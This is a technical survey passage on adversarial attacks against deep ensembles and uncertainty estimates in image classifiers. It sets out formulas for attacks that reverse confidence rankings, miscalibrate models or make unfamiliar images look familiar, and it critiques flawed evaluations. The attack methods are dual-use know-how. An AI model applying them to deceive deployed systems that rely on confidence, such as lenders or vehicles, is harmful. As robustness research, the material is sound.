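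Transfer also varies with the architecture. For the older VGG11 network trained with SGD, 58.6 per cent of the 40-step perturbations transferred. Perturbations computed on VGG networks fooled ResNets more often than those computed on ResNets fooled VGG networks.

The transfer rate differed little between pairs of seeds, so no pair was unusually safe. Ravikumar and colleagues conclude that initialisation hardly matters, which goes a little too far because they did not test pairs of networks with the same starting weights for comparison.

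### Different functions with shared weaknesses

The best-known explanation of why deep ensembles work is based on how different their members are. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared networks trained from separate random starts with networks taken from various points of a single training run, and with variants of one finished network made by dropout or random changes to its weights. The variants could lie far from the original in weight space and still make nearly the same predictions. Networks from separate starts had almost orthogonal weight vectors, and their predictions differed much more.

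The difference was clearest on unfamiliar images. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 classified house numbers from SVHN, a measure of disagreement based on Kullback–Leibler divergence was 0.384 for networks trained from separate starts, 0.153 for networks taken from different points in one training run, and between 0.034 and 0.155 for three kinds of sampled variants. Fort and colleagues also connected pairs of solutions by curved, low-loss paths through weight space. Accuracy hardly changed along these paths, but the predictions did, so networks with equal loss can compute different functions.

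Networks that learn "different functions" can still agree on most familiar images, however. Fort and colleagues derive how often two networks would give different labels if their errors were unrelated. For two networks that are each 90 per cent accurate on ten classes, the rate is 18.9 per cent of images. They would agree on the other 81 per cent, and the real networks disagreed less often than unrelated errors would predict. Comparing labels also does not show how the networks respond to small changes in the images on which they agree.

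A simplified linear model shows how ensemble members can disagree yet share a weakness. The weights of member m are w_m = s + r_m, where the training data determine s, and r_m is left over from the random start. This split arises because each step of gradient descent on a linear model adds a combination of training images to the weights, so any direction absent from all those images keeps its initial weight.

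Suppose s has length 1, each r_m has length 2, and all these vectors are at right angles to one another. The cosine between any two members is then 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, about the value Wu and colleagues measured. The members give unrelated scores to an unfamiliar input that lies in the leftover directions, so they disagree. Shifting a familiar image along s changes every member's score by the same amount, so the shift creates no disagreement.

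Averaging five members leaves s unchanged and shortens the leftover part from 2 to 0.89. The total length falls from 2.24 to 1.34, the factor of 0.60 in the earlier table. With unlimited members, only s remains. Averaging therefore reduces the sensitivities that come from chance and keeps those that every member learned from the data.

Real networks are not linear, and their gradients change from image to image, so this is an illustration and not a proof. But it fits both the disagreement on SVHN and the high transfer rates on CIFAR-10. It also implies that a perturbation along the shared directions can make all the members wrong together, and their disagreement would then not reveal the error.

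### Training members to differ

If shared gradients are the problem, an obvious solution is to train the members to have different ones. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) supported this idea by finding that, among the defences it tested, the cosine between gradients predicted almost perfectly how well attacks transferred. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) introduced GAL, which adds a penalty for aligned gradients to the training loss. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) introduced ADP, which instead rewards members for distributing probability differently over the wrong classes. ADP had a reported accuracy of 48.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 under attack with a budget of 0.01.

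*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) found reasons to doubt that figure. The original test of ADP used only ten steps for its main attacks, probably too few to find the strongest perturbations. At a budget of 0.02, the ADP ensemble also appeared more robust than a leading network trained on adversarial examples (30.4 against 27.8 per cent), which was unlikely because ADP was not trained against attacks.

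*TRS* retested these methods with more steps and explained why different gradients are not enough. Two networks can have decision boundaries that run very close together overall but zigzag so that they meet at right angles almost everywhere. Their gradients are then orthogonal at nearly every image, yet the same perturbation crosses both boundaries. The paper proves that orthogonal gradients guarantee low transfer only if the networks are also smooth, meaning their gradients change slowly (a small β).

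The TRS method therefore penalises alignment and also looks for the steepest point near each training image to flatten it. The next table gives the accuracy of CIFAR-10 ensembles in that paper's tests.

| Training method | One step, budget 0.02 | 50 steps, budget 0.01 | 50 steps, budget 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 58.8% | 13.8% | 0.9% |
| GAL | 19.2% | 13.0% | 2.5% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 39.1% | 13.0% |
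| Orthogonal gradients only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Orthogonal and small gradients at the image | 35.8% | 17.1% | 1.2% |
| TRS | 44.2% | 50.6% | 15.8% |

DVERGE trains members to rely on different fragile features of the images. The ensembles in the fourth row kept 56.1 per cent accuracy against a single step but none against 50 smaller steps with half the budget, which is the clearest evidence against relying on orthogonality alone. Orthogonality at the original image stops a one-step attack from finding a shared direction, but a multi-step attack can find one after moving a little way. TRS did best against the 50-step attack, though its accuracy fell to 15.8 per cent at a budget of 0.02, well below the common 8/255. TRS was also slow to train. Wu and colleagues timed it at 4,106 seconds per pass through the training data for three networks, compared with 54 seconds for ordinary training.

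Wu and colleagues tried a method that needs less computation, applying dropout differently in each member's last hidden layer. Their ensemble of three kept 42.7 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an iterative attack with perturbations limited to 0.02, while an ordinary ensemble kept 6.0 per cent. The attack may have been weak, because ADP kept 38.2 per cent in the same test but only 0.9 per cent at that limit in the *TRS* test. The new ensemble's gradients were also about two million times smaller than the ordinary ensemble's at the median. Gradients that small can prevent an attack from finding a damaging perturbation even when one lies close by, a problem known as gradient masking. Some of the gain may still be real, because the method also raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 40.3 to 65.1 per cent against perturbations computed on substitute networks with the same limit.

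Masking explains the failure of another ensemble that *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examined. Each member learned a different two-way division of the classes, and the combined answers worked like an error-correcting code. The reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57 per cent at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40 per cent at 0.5. The second figure should have aroused suspicion, because a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image uniformly grey. Reported accuracy was high because a numerically unstable sequence of logarithms corrupted the gradients. Attacking the networks' outputs before that step cut accuracy at 0.031 to below 20 per cent, and repeated attempts with different target classes and starting points cut it to below 5 per cent.

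Such reversals are common for defences of all kinds. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) argued that combining weak defences does not produce a strong one. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) applied a standard set of attacks to more than 50 published models and found lower accuracy than reported for all but one, often by more than 10 per cent.

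A more recent defence averages predictions from several layers of one network at several noisy image resolutions, so it is not a deep ensemble in the usual sense. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62 to 11 per cent with perturbations of up to 8/255. Attack results need checking too, because an earlier version of their evaluation had a bug, since corrected, that made the perturbations ten times larger than the limit.

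Training can reduce how well perturbations transfer between networks, but this protects an ensemble only from attackers who lack access to some of its members. *What's in the box?!* (2021) trained four models so that a perturbation against one would not fool the others, with the aim of deploying one of them, chosen at random. When the attack combined several models, those left out stayed fairly accurate, but the accuracy of every model included fell to nearly zero. An attacker with white-box access to a deep ensemble can include all its members.

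## Perturbations that leave the label alone and reverse the confidence ranking

The attacks in the previous section were designed to make an ensemble predict the wrong class. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) introduced an attack that lowers the model's confidence in its correct predictions and raises its confidence in the wrong ones, without changing any prediction. Accuracy stays the same, so anyone who monitors only accuracy will not notice the attack.

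Reversing the confidence ranking harms any system that acts on its most confident predictions. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a lender that grants loans only when its model is very confident that the applicant will repay. If an attacker raises the model's confidence when it wrongly predicts repayment, more of the accepted borrowers will default.

### How the attack works

Let κ be the model's confidence in the class it predicts for an image x. The attack computes the gradient of κ once and moves every input value by ε:

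x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ κ) if the prediction is correct

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ κ) if the prediction is wrong

This is the fast gradient sign method with confidence in place of the loss. If the perturbation changes the predicted class, the attack halves ε and tries again, up to 15 times. If every attempt fails, it returns the original image. The average perturbation is therefore smaller than the budget. With full access and a budget of 0.005, it was 0.0022 for a single ResNet50 and 0.0033 for an ensemble of five. For an ensemble, κ is the averaged probability of the predicted class, so these experiments test the ensemble's confidence and not the disagreement between its members.

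A perturbation changes a label only if it pushes the image across a decision boundary. Reversing the confidence ranking of two predictions usually takes a smaller perturbation. Suppose a two-class model has a confidence of 0.9 in a correct prediction and 0.6 in a wrong one. The differences between its logits are then 2.20 and 0.41. Changing the first label requires reducing its difference from 2.20 to below zero. An attacker who perturbs both images can swap their ranking by lowering the first difference and raising the second by about 0.90 each, which brings both confidences to about 0.79. If the images are equally sensitive, each needs about 41 per cent of the perturbation required to change the first label. The attacker doesn't have to reverse every pair, because each wrong prediction that overtakes a correct one makes the AURC worse.

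### Results with substitute models

Galil and El-Yaniv tested the attack on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. In the black-box version, the attacker can query the target only for its predicted labels. For the single ResNet50, the substitute models were ten other ResNet50s. For an ensemble of five ResNet50s, the substitutes were either other ResNet50s or a mixture of EfficientNet, MobileNetV2 and VGG networks. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000.

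| Model under attack | Substitutes | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ResNet50 | ResNet50 | 69.9 | 141.9 | 436.9 | 456.6 |
| Ensemble of five | ResNet50 | 63.8 | 82.7 | 279.1 | 381.0 |
| Ensemble of five | Other architectures | 63.8 | 74.6 | 182.1 | 290.8 |

Accuracy was 76.01 per cent for the single network and 77.61 per cent for the ensemble, with or without the attack.

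Two reference values help in reading these numbers. If confidence ranked the predictions at random, the expected AURC would be the error rate, or 240 for the single network and 224 for the ensemble on this scale. The worst case is a ranking that puts every error first. If r is the error rate, risk is then 1 until coverage reaches r, and r divided by coverage after that. Its average over all coverages is

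worst AURC = r(1 − ln r)

This gives 582 for the single network and 559 for the ensemble. At ε = 0.005, matching substitutes therefore made the ensemble's confidence ranking worse than random, and the single network's much worse still. With substitutes of other architectures, the ensemble's ranking remained better than random.

The fair comparison for the single network's 436.9 is 279.1, since both attacks used ResNet50 substitutes. The 182.1 has no single-network counterpart, because Galil and El-Yaniv did not attack a single ResNet50 through other architectures. They did attack four single networks with other architectures through ResNet50 substitutes at the same budget, which gave AURCs from 185.1 to 236.9. A mismatch between substitute and target thus seems to protect single networks too, and it may explain much of the ensemble's good result.

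### Full access and the size of the ensemble

Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked ensembles of three, five and ten ResNet50 networks, with full access to every member. The last column below shows the worst possible AURC, calculated with the formula above.

| Members | Accuracy (%) | No attack | ε = 0.00005 | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.01 | 69.9 | 86.1 | 269.0 | 555.4 | 582 |
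| 3 | 77.20 | 65.3 | 74.4 | 176.9 | 533.4 | 565 |
| 5 | 77.61 | 63.8 | 71.2 | 154.8 | 523.3 | 559 |
| 10 | 77.82 | 63.0 | 68.8 | 133.7 | 510.5 | 556 |

Larger ensembles had a lower AURC at every budget, and all of them did better than the single network. The difference was most useful at ε = 0.0005, where the single network's ranking was worse than random but the AURC of the ensemble of ten had only about doubled. By linear interpolation, the single network would reach that AURC at about a third of the budget.

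At the smallest budget, AURC rose by 16.2 for the single network and by 9.1, 7.4 and 5.8 for the three ensembles. The ensembles' increases are 56, 46 and 36 per cent of the single network's, close to the 58, 45 and 32 per cent that the earlier formula for averaged gradients gives when the members' gradients are at right angles. The comparison is rough because AURC need not rise in proportion to the change in confidence, but averaging seems to protect well against very small steps.

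Adding members increases the perturbation needed to do a given amount of damage, but even ten members give little protection at ε = 0.005. AURC rose about eightfold for the single network and all three ensembles, reaching 92 to 95 per cent of each model's worst possible value. The ensemble of ten still had an AURC 45 points below the single network's, but its worst possible value is also 27 points lower because it makes fewer errors.

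When Galil and El-Yaniv attacked a single EfficientNetB0 at this budget, with full access to the model, nearly all of the most confident 20 per cent of its predictions were wrong.

### Perturbations smaller than one grey level

A budget of 0.005 is about 1.3 of the 255 steps, or grey levels, in an ordinary image file, while 0.0005 is about 0.13 of a level and 0.00005 about 0.013. If the original values are whole numbers, saving the perturbed image in such a file rounds away any change of less than half a level, which would completely undo the attack at the two smaller budgets.

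The results at those budgets show how sensitive the networks are, but an attacker could exploit that sensitivity only by passing unrounded numbers directly to the model. This also weakens the case for ensembles, because their clearest advantage was at a budget of 0.0005 against an attacker with full access.

Instead of changing every value by an eighth of a level, an attacker limited to image files could change the eighth of the values with the largest gradients by a whole level. As long as the linear approximation holds, this moves confidence at least as much. A whole-level change exceeds a budget of 0.0005 but stays within 0.005.

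Rounding would also alter the attack at 0.005. A full step of 1.3 levels would become one level. A step halved once, to 0.64 levels, would also become one level and might then change the label, while a step halved twice would round to zero. The AURC figures at this budget are therefore only a rough guide to results on saved images.

### The need for labels and the single step

The attacker has to know whether the prediction is correct in order to choose the direction of each step. Galil and El-Yaniv call this a weakness for large-scale attacks and suggest using another accurate model to guess the true labels. Each wrong guess about whether a prediction is correct would push confidence in the direction that helps the defender. An attacker might instead ignore the true labels and raise confidence in one kind of answer, such as "approve the loan".

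The single step has the opposite effect, because it makes the attack weaker than it could be. With matching substitutes, the ensemble's error rate at coverages above 45 per cent was slightly higher at ε = 0.005 than at 0.05. A well-designed attack should never do worse with a larger budget, since it can leave part of the budget unused. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that the large step overshoots and that many small steps would work better. Their figures are therefore a lower bound on the damage from an attacker who knows the labels, but they do not apply to one who has to guess them.

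Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, propose a measure that needs no labels. For each image, they search for the lowest and highest uncertainty that a perturbation within the budget can produce. This range covers what any uncertainty attack within the budget could do to that image. An attacker can reverse the confidence ranking of a correct and a wrong prediction if the lowest confidence reachable for the correct one is below the highest reachable for the wrong one.

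### Attacks on calibration

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, separate the two directions of attack and measure the damage by ECE instead of AURC. Their underconfidence attack lowers confidence on every image, and their overconfidence attack raises it. Their maximum miscalibration attack follows the same rule as Galil and El-Yaniv's, and a fourth moves each confidence towards a random target. All four must leave the predicted label unchanged.

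The table shows the black-box results on CIFAR-100 for a ResNet-50 (88.1 per cent accurate) and a Vision Transformer (93.5 per cent accurate). The attack makes random changes to the image and keeps those that move the confidence in the intended direction.

| Attack | ResNet-50: ECE | ResNet-50: mean confidence | Transformer: ECE | Transformer: mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.916 | 0.064 | 0.882 |
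| Underconfidence | 0.540 | 0.465 | 0.572 | 0.404 |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 | 0.996 | 0.043 | 0.974 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 0.502 | 0.616 | 0.431 |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 0.514 | 0.549 | 0.471 |

Raising confidence did little harm to ECE because the models were accurate. A model that is 88.1 per cent accurate and completely confident in every prediction has an ECE of only 0.119. The Transformer started out underconfident, so the overconfidence attack improved its ECE. Even when ECE is low, a system that accepts predictions above a fixed confidence threshold will probably accept most of the errors of a model with a mean confidence of 0.974.

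Lowering confidence was also easier than raising it. For ResNet-50 predictions with a confidence near 0.9, a drop of ten percentage points took 8.5 queries on average, while a rise to about 0.99 took 36.5. Much of this difference comes from the softmax function. With two classes, going from 0.9 to 0.8 changes the difference between the logits by 0.81, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 changes it by 2.40.

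These attacks were harder to detect than ordinary adversarial ones. On CIFAR-100, one detector had an AUROC of 0.998 against the ordinary black-box attack, but only 0.78 to 0.90 against three of the calibration attacks. On traffic signs, two of the three detectors still scored above 0.92 against gradient-based versions of these attacks.

The only ensemble Obadinma and colleagues tested averaged one ResNet-50 and one Vision Transformer, so it was not a deep ensemble in the sense used here. They computed the perturbations on the Transformer alone. Gradient-based underconfidence perturbations lowered the pair's mean confidence from 0.920 to 0.637 but raised its ECE only from 0.028 to 0.048. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so the pair's accuracy must have fallen from at least 89 per cent to below 70 per cent. The perturbations therefore did not preserve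 the pair's labels, although they preserved the Transformer's. The test shows that such perturbations transfer to a mixed ensemble. It does not measure how well several copies of one architecture would withstand an attack that keeps the ensemble's own labels.

Correcting the confidence values afterwards offers limited help. After the maximum miscalibration attack on CIFAR-100, a ResNet-50 with temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.643, slightly worse than with no correction. Obadinma and colleagues' own method, compression scaling, reduced the ECE to 0.218 by moving low confidences into a higher and narrower range. However, it relies on the model being accurate, and raising the whole scale does not put correct predictions back above wrong ones. Adversarial training did little for the one adversarially trained network that Galil and El-Yaniv tested. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben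 Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) reports that several newer versions of adversarial training improve accuracy under attack but make the confidence ranking worse.

### Attacks since 2025

Later attacks drop the two restrictions in Galil and El-Yaniv's design. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025), the attacker chooses a whole target distribution over the answers and moves the input in many small steps until the prediction resembles it. Because the attacker chooses the target, the method needs no true labels, only samples from the model's predictions. For a Bayesian model, estimating the gradient from a limited number of samples takes some care, but an ensemble of five has only five predictions to average, so the attacker can compute the gradient exactly.

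In the most thorough follow-up, *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked four models that answer questions about images. They used three benchmarks and a budget of 8/255, about six times Galil and El-Yaniv's 0.005. They took many small steps, saved each result as an ordinary 8-bit image and checked that the model still gave exactly the same answer, so rounding cannot explain their results.

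AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, was computed for seven ways of reading confidence from the model. Without an attack, the median AUROC over the seven was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and benchmark. An attacker who knew which answers were correct reduced the median to 0.09 or less in every case.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tried an attacker without labels, who lowers high confidence and raises low confidence. On the two confidence measures they could test fairly, AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46, still worse than chance. The attack works because the original confidence is a good guide to which answers are correct. If the original AUROC is 0.78, completely reversing the order makes it 0.22. The same arithmetic applies to an ensemble, so the better it ranks its answers on clean inputs, the better an attacker without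 labels can tell which way to push the confidence.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested a separate model that judged whether each answer was correct, but they did not attack ensembles or other methods that combine several predictions. The model's average AUROC was 0.655 on clean images. Under attack, it was 0.571 when the attacker had no access to the model, 0.480 when the attacker could query its confidence, and 0.287 with full access. Some of the protection came from the attacker's lack of access, as with the ResNet50 ensemble attacked through other architectures.

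Results for other kinds of data are more mixed. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) applied calibration attacks to graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them. Raising confidence was easy, but lowering it often failed, the reverse of what Obadinma and colleagues found for images. One reason is that the attacker changes whole links, and changing a single link can alter the label. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studied the confidence that language models state in words. ECE rose in most cases for GPT-4 but followed no consistent pattern for Llama-3-70B.

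## Perturbations that make unfamiliar images look familiar

The image attacks described so far perturb images that belong to one of the model's classes. An out-of-distribution image belongs to none of them, so every prediction on it is wrong and the model should be unsure. Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, perturbed such images to raise the model's confidence, so that a system would accept predictions it would otherwise have rejected. Their example is a self-driving car in extreme weather. Its vision system should be unsure about road scenes unlike its training data, but an attacker could alter the camera images to make it confident.

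In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) perturbed unfamiliar data to look familiar, and familiar data to look unfamiliar. They attacked single networks that output a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities) and found that these networks could not reliably tell the two kinds of data apart. Zeng and colleagues later extended this work to deep ensembles.

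### The attack and the rejection rate

Suppose a system accepts a prediction only if its confidence is at least 0.9. The rejection rate is the share of images that fall short:

R = 1 − (images with confidence of at least 0.9) / (all images)

When all the images are unfamiliar, a higher rate is better. The rate changes only when an image crosses the threshold, so raising a confidence from 0.5 to 0.89 does not affect it. Zeng and colleagues therefore also report the mean predictive entropy, which can reach 2.30 with ten classes.

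Their attack takes the class ŷ that the model already predicts and makes the model more confident in it. Each step moves every input value by η, and a clipping operation then keeps the total change within ε:

x′ ← clip(x′ − η · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x′, ŷ)))

Lowering the standard loss, −ln p(ŷ), raises the confidence. The attacker needs full access to the model but no true labels. Galil and El-Yaniv's attacker had to know whether each prediction was correct, but every prediction on an unfamiliar image is wrong, so this attacker always raises the confidence.

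Disagreement among its members should give an ensemble some resistance to these perturbations. Suppose three of five members give "dog" a probability of 0.95 and the other two give it 0.05, so the ensemble's confidence is 0.59. To reach 0.9, the five probabilities must add up to 4.5. Even if the first three rise to 1, the other two must rise to an average of 0.75. With two classes, that means shifting the difference between the two logits by about 4.0 in each of those two members. A single network with a confidence of 0.59 needs a shift of only about 1.8 to reach 0.9.

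### Results for ensembles and single networks

Zeng and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST digits and tested them on NotMNIST letters. They also trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on SVHN house numbers. The perturbation budget was 0.1 (about 25 grey levels) for the letters and 0.016 (about four) for the house numbers. They do not state how many networks were in each ensemble.

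They tested plain ensembles, ensembles whose members had undergone adversarial training, and three methods that use a single network:

- DUQ, from *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), measures how far an image's features (the network's internal description of it) lie from the centre of the nearest class.
- SNGP, from *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain further from the training data. It also constrains the hidden layers so that they roughly preserve distances between images.
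- DUE also puts a Gaussian process on top of a constrained network, but trains it with variational inference.

The table gives the rejection rates. The adversarially trained ensembles had training budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on MNIST, and 0.016 and 0.031 on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Letters, clean | Letters, attacked | House numbers, clean | House numbers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 44% | 26% | 53% | 43% |
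| Adversarially trained ensemble, smaller budget | 60% | 44% | 93% | 65% |
| Adversarially trained ensemble, larger budget | 65% | 52% | 98% | 90% |
| DUQ | 98% | 78% | 100% | 72% |
| DUE | 69% | 1% | 95% | 81% |
| SNGP | 80% | 17% | 90% | 2% |

SNGP did worst on the house numbers, accepting 10 per cent of them before the attack and 98 per cent after it. The plain ensemble's acceptance rate rose by only ten points, but it had less room to rise because the ensemble already accepted 47 per cent of the unperturbed house numbers. DUQ, DUE and both adversarially trained ensembles accepted less than 47 per cent even under attack. The plain ensemble's small increase is therefore weak evidence that it is the safer choice.

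The results also omit rejection rates for familiar images, which matter because a model that is never confident rejects every image, familiar or not. Adversarial training raised the ensemble's rejection rate on clean house numbers from 53 to 93 or 98 per cent, but part of that gain may come from lower confidence on all images, including those from CIFAR-10.

The problem is clearest for DUQ, which outputs a separate closeness score for each class. Zeng and colleagues converted these scores into probabilities, possibly by dividing each score by the total. In that case, an image exactly at the centre of one class, scoring 1 for that class and 0.05 for each of the other nine, would have a confidence of only 0.69, and the system would reject it even though it is familiar.

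### A larger budget that helped the defender

Zeng and colleagues repeated the attack with larger budgets. These are the rejection rates for the house numbers.

| Method | Clean | ε = 0.016 | ε = 0.031 | ε = 0.063 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 53% | 39% | 59% | 76% |
| Adversarially trained ensemble, smaller budget | 93% | 65% | 48% | 42% |
| Adversarially trained ensemble, larger budget | 98% | 90% | 80% | 70% |
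| DUQ | 100% | 72% | 13% | 4% |
| DUE | 95% | 81% | 80% | 82% |
| SNGP | 90% | 2% | 2% | 0% |

The plain ensemble's rate at 0.016 is 39 per cent here but 43 per cent in the earlier table, although the budget and the reported entropy are the same. The paper does not explain the difference. With the lower figure, the attack reduced the rate by 14 points instead of 10.

At the two larger budgets, the attack raised the plain ensemble's mean entropy instead of lowering it as intended. Mean entropy was 0.45 on the clean images, 0.34 at the smallest budget, and 0.51 and 0.68 at the larger two. At a budget of 0.063, the ensemble rejected 76 per cent of the perturbed images, compared with 53 per cent of the clean ones. Taken at face value, these results make the plain ensemble more robust at this budget than either of the adversarially trained ensembles.

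Zeng and colleagues suggest that the best budget differs from one data set to another. But a well-designed attack never does worse with a larger budget, so the rejection rate should have stayed at 39 per cent or lower. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) says that an attack is probably flawed if its success ever falls as the budget grows, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) also treats it as a warning sign when an attack doesn't improve with a larger budget.

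The ensembles probably faced a weaker attack than the other methods. Zeng and colleagues write that they used a single gradient step on the ensembles, to match the one-step attack used in adversarial training, though their table captions describe ten steps for every method. If the ensembles did face only one step, they can be compared fairly with each other but not with DUQ, DUE and SNGP.

A single large step can overshoot, as Galil and El-Yaniv suggested of their own attack. Suppose a step changes the difference between the logits by 2t − t², where t is the budget divided by 0.016. The change is 1 at a budget of 0.016, almost zero at 0.031 and about −8 at 0.063. Real networks need not follow this curve, but it shows how a short step can raise confidence while a longer step in the same direction lowers it.

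A single step is also poorly suited to bringing disagreeing members into agreement. Very confident members have small gradients, so a member that gives "dog" a probability of 0.001 has little influence on the step's direction. Several steps could raise that probability and, with it, the member's influence.

Other results only partly fit this explanation. DUQ's rejection rate fell steadily as the attack budget grew, as it should when an attack works. The adversarially trained ensembles showed no reversal on the house numbers, possibly because their training had made their predictions smoother. But on the letters, the entropy of the ensemble with the larger training budget fell from 0.72 without an attack to 0.58 and 0.53 at attack budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, then rose to 0.73 at 0.3. DUE's rejection rate on the house numbers hardly changed as the attack budget quadrupled, so its apparent robustness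 may also reflect an attack that got stuck.

The fall from 98 to only 90 per cent for the ensemble with the larger training budget needs particular caution, because this ensemble was trained with the fast gradient sign method and tested only with that attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises against relying on that method alone. It also warns that testing a model with the attack used in its training probably overestimates robustness, because the training can cause gradient masking against that attack.

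### How much one step can miss

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, compared one-step and 40-step attacks on the same architecture and pair of data sets. They tested three approximate Bayesian methods, including MC dropout, but no deep ensembles. Their perturbation budget was 8/255 (about 0.031), the same as Zeng and colleagues used.

Half of the test images came from CIFAR-10 and half from SVHN, and every prediction on an SVHN image counted as an error. Feng and colleagues perturbed only the SVHN images, to lower their predictive entropy. They then rejected the most uncertain images, varying the rejected share from 0 to 99 per cent, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images across these shares.

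For MC dropout, this average was 77.5 per cent without an attack, 75.3 per cent after one step and 15.3 per cent after 40 steps. The other two methods lost only two to six percentage points after one step, but also fell to about 15 per cent after 40.

A figure of 15 per cent is about as low as the average can go. In the worst case, the model rejects every familiar image before any unfamiliar one. If it classifies all the familiar images correctly, its accuracy after rejecting a share r of the images is (0.5 − r)/(1 − r) until r reaches one half, and zero after that. The average is

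0.5 − 0.5 ln 2 = 0.153

(Feng and colleagues give a lower limit of 12.5 per cent, which assumes that accuracy falls linearly.) The 40-step attack therefore almost completely reversed the ranking, while the one-step attack barely affected it. A deep ensemble might resist the 40-step attack better, but its rejection rate after a single step is not enough to tell.

### Smaller perturbations of a Bayesian network

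Arce and colleagues also attacked a small Bayesian network with two hidden layers of ten units each, trained by variational inference. They tried to remove the difference between the network's entropy on MNIST digits and on NotMNIST letters by perturbing the digits to raise it and the letters to lower it.

The Euclidean length of the whole perturbation could be at most 0.5. An attacker who spread this evenly over the 784 pixels would change each by about 0.018, less than a fifth of the 0.1 that Zeng and colleagues allowed. The attacker could instead change a few pixels by much more.

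At this budget, the attack on the letters nearly eliminated the entropy gap between them and unperturbed digits. Raising the entropy of the digits was even easier. One reason may be that an averaged prediction is confident only if nearly all the sampled networks favour the same class, so making some of them disagree is enough to raise its entropy. In a balanced mixture of digits and letters, accuracy on the accepted images fell sharply at every acceptance level.

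Zeng and colleagues attacked only unfamiliar images, but making familiar images look unfamiliar also does harm, because a system would then send ordinary cases to a person for review. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) reports that existing detectors that perturb the input, such as ODIN and PRO, resist attacks in one direction but remain vulnerable in the other.

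The results of Arce and colleagues apply only partly to deep ensembles. Their variational method draws all its networks from one fitted distribution over the weights. Such networks tend to be more alike than separately trained ones, so a single perturbation can probably shift all their predictions more easily. The network was also tiny by current standards. In a supplementary experiment, Arce and colleagues attack the predictive entropy of a deep ensemble with little change to their method, but they report the result only as a graph.

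Another experiment by Feng and colleagues suggests that averaging more varied networks may help. They trained networks on MNIST and used clothing images from FashionMNIST as the unfamiliar data. Under the 40-step attack with a budget of 0.3, MC dropout and the two variational methods scored between 15 and 20 per cent on the same measure as before. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive method that samples networks from the posterior much more faithfully, scored 47 per cent, slightly worse than the 50 per cent expected from rejecting images at random. Part of its advantage may come from the attack, which used only ten sampled networks to compute each step, whereas an attacker with full access to an ensemble of five can use every member.

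## Perturbations that erase disagreement: ensembles compared with dropout

Unlike a single network, an ensemble has disagreement between its members. The attacks described so far targeted the averaged prediction and affected disagreement only indirectly. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues attacked the disagreement itself in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023). They concluded that deep ensembles were the least robust of the methods they tested and that MC dropout tended to be the most robust. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had found that ensembles did better than MC dropout on unperturbed images, and ensembles had withstood the 2021 ranking attacks better than a single network.

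### Two ways to lower uncertainty

Because an uncertainty estimate has no true value to check it against, Ledda and colleagues call an estimate good if it is higher where errors are more likely. An attack succeeds, by their definition, if it breaks this relationship. An attacker could raise the uncertainty, so that doctors waste time on ordinary scans, or lower it, so that they trust predictions they should have checked. Their experiments test only attacks that lower it.

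One attack minimises the variance between members:

V = (1/M) Σ_m ‖p_m − p̄‖²

Here p_m is the list of class probabilities from member m, and p̄ is the average of these lists. The variance is zero whenever all members give the same probabilities, even if those are 0.6 and 0.4. This attack can therefore remove disagreement without making the ensemble confident.

The other attack minimises −ln p̄(ŷ), where ŷ is the class the ensemble already predicts. Zeng and colleagues had used the same objective on unfamiliar images. The attack pulls all the members towards ŷ, which lowers each member's uncertainty as well as their disagreement. Ledda and colleagues call it the stabilising attack. Neither attack needs the true labels.

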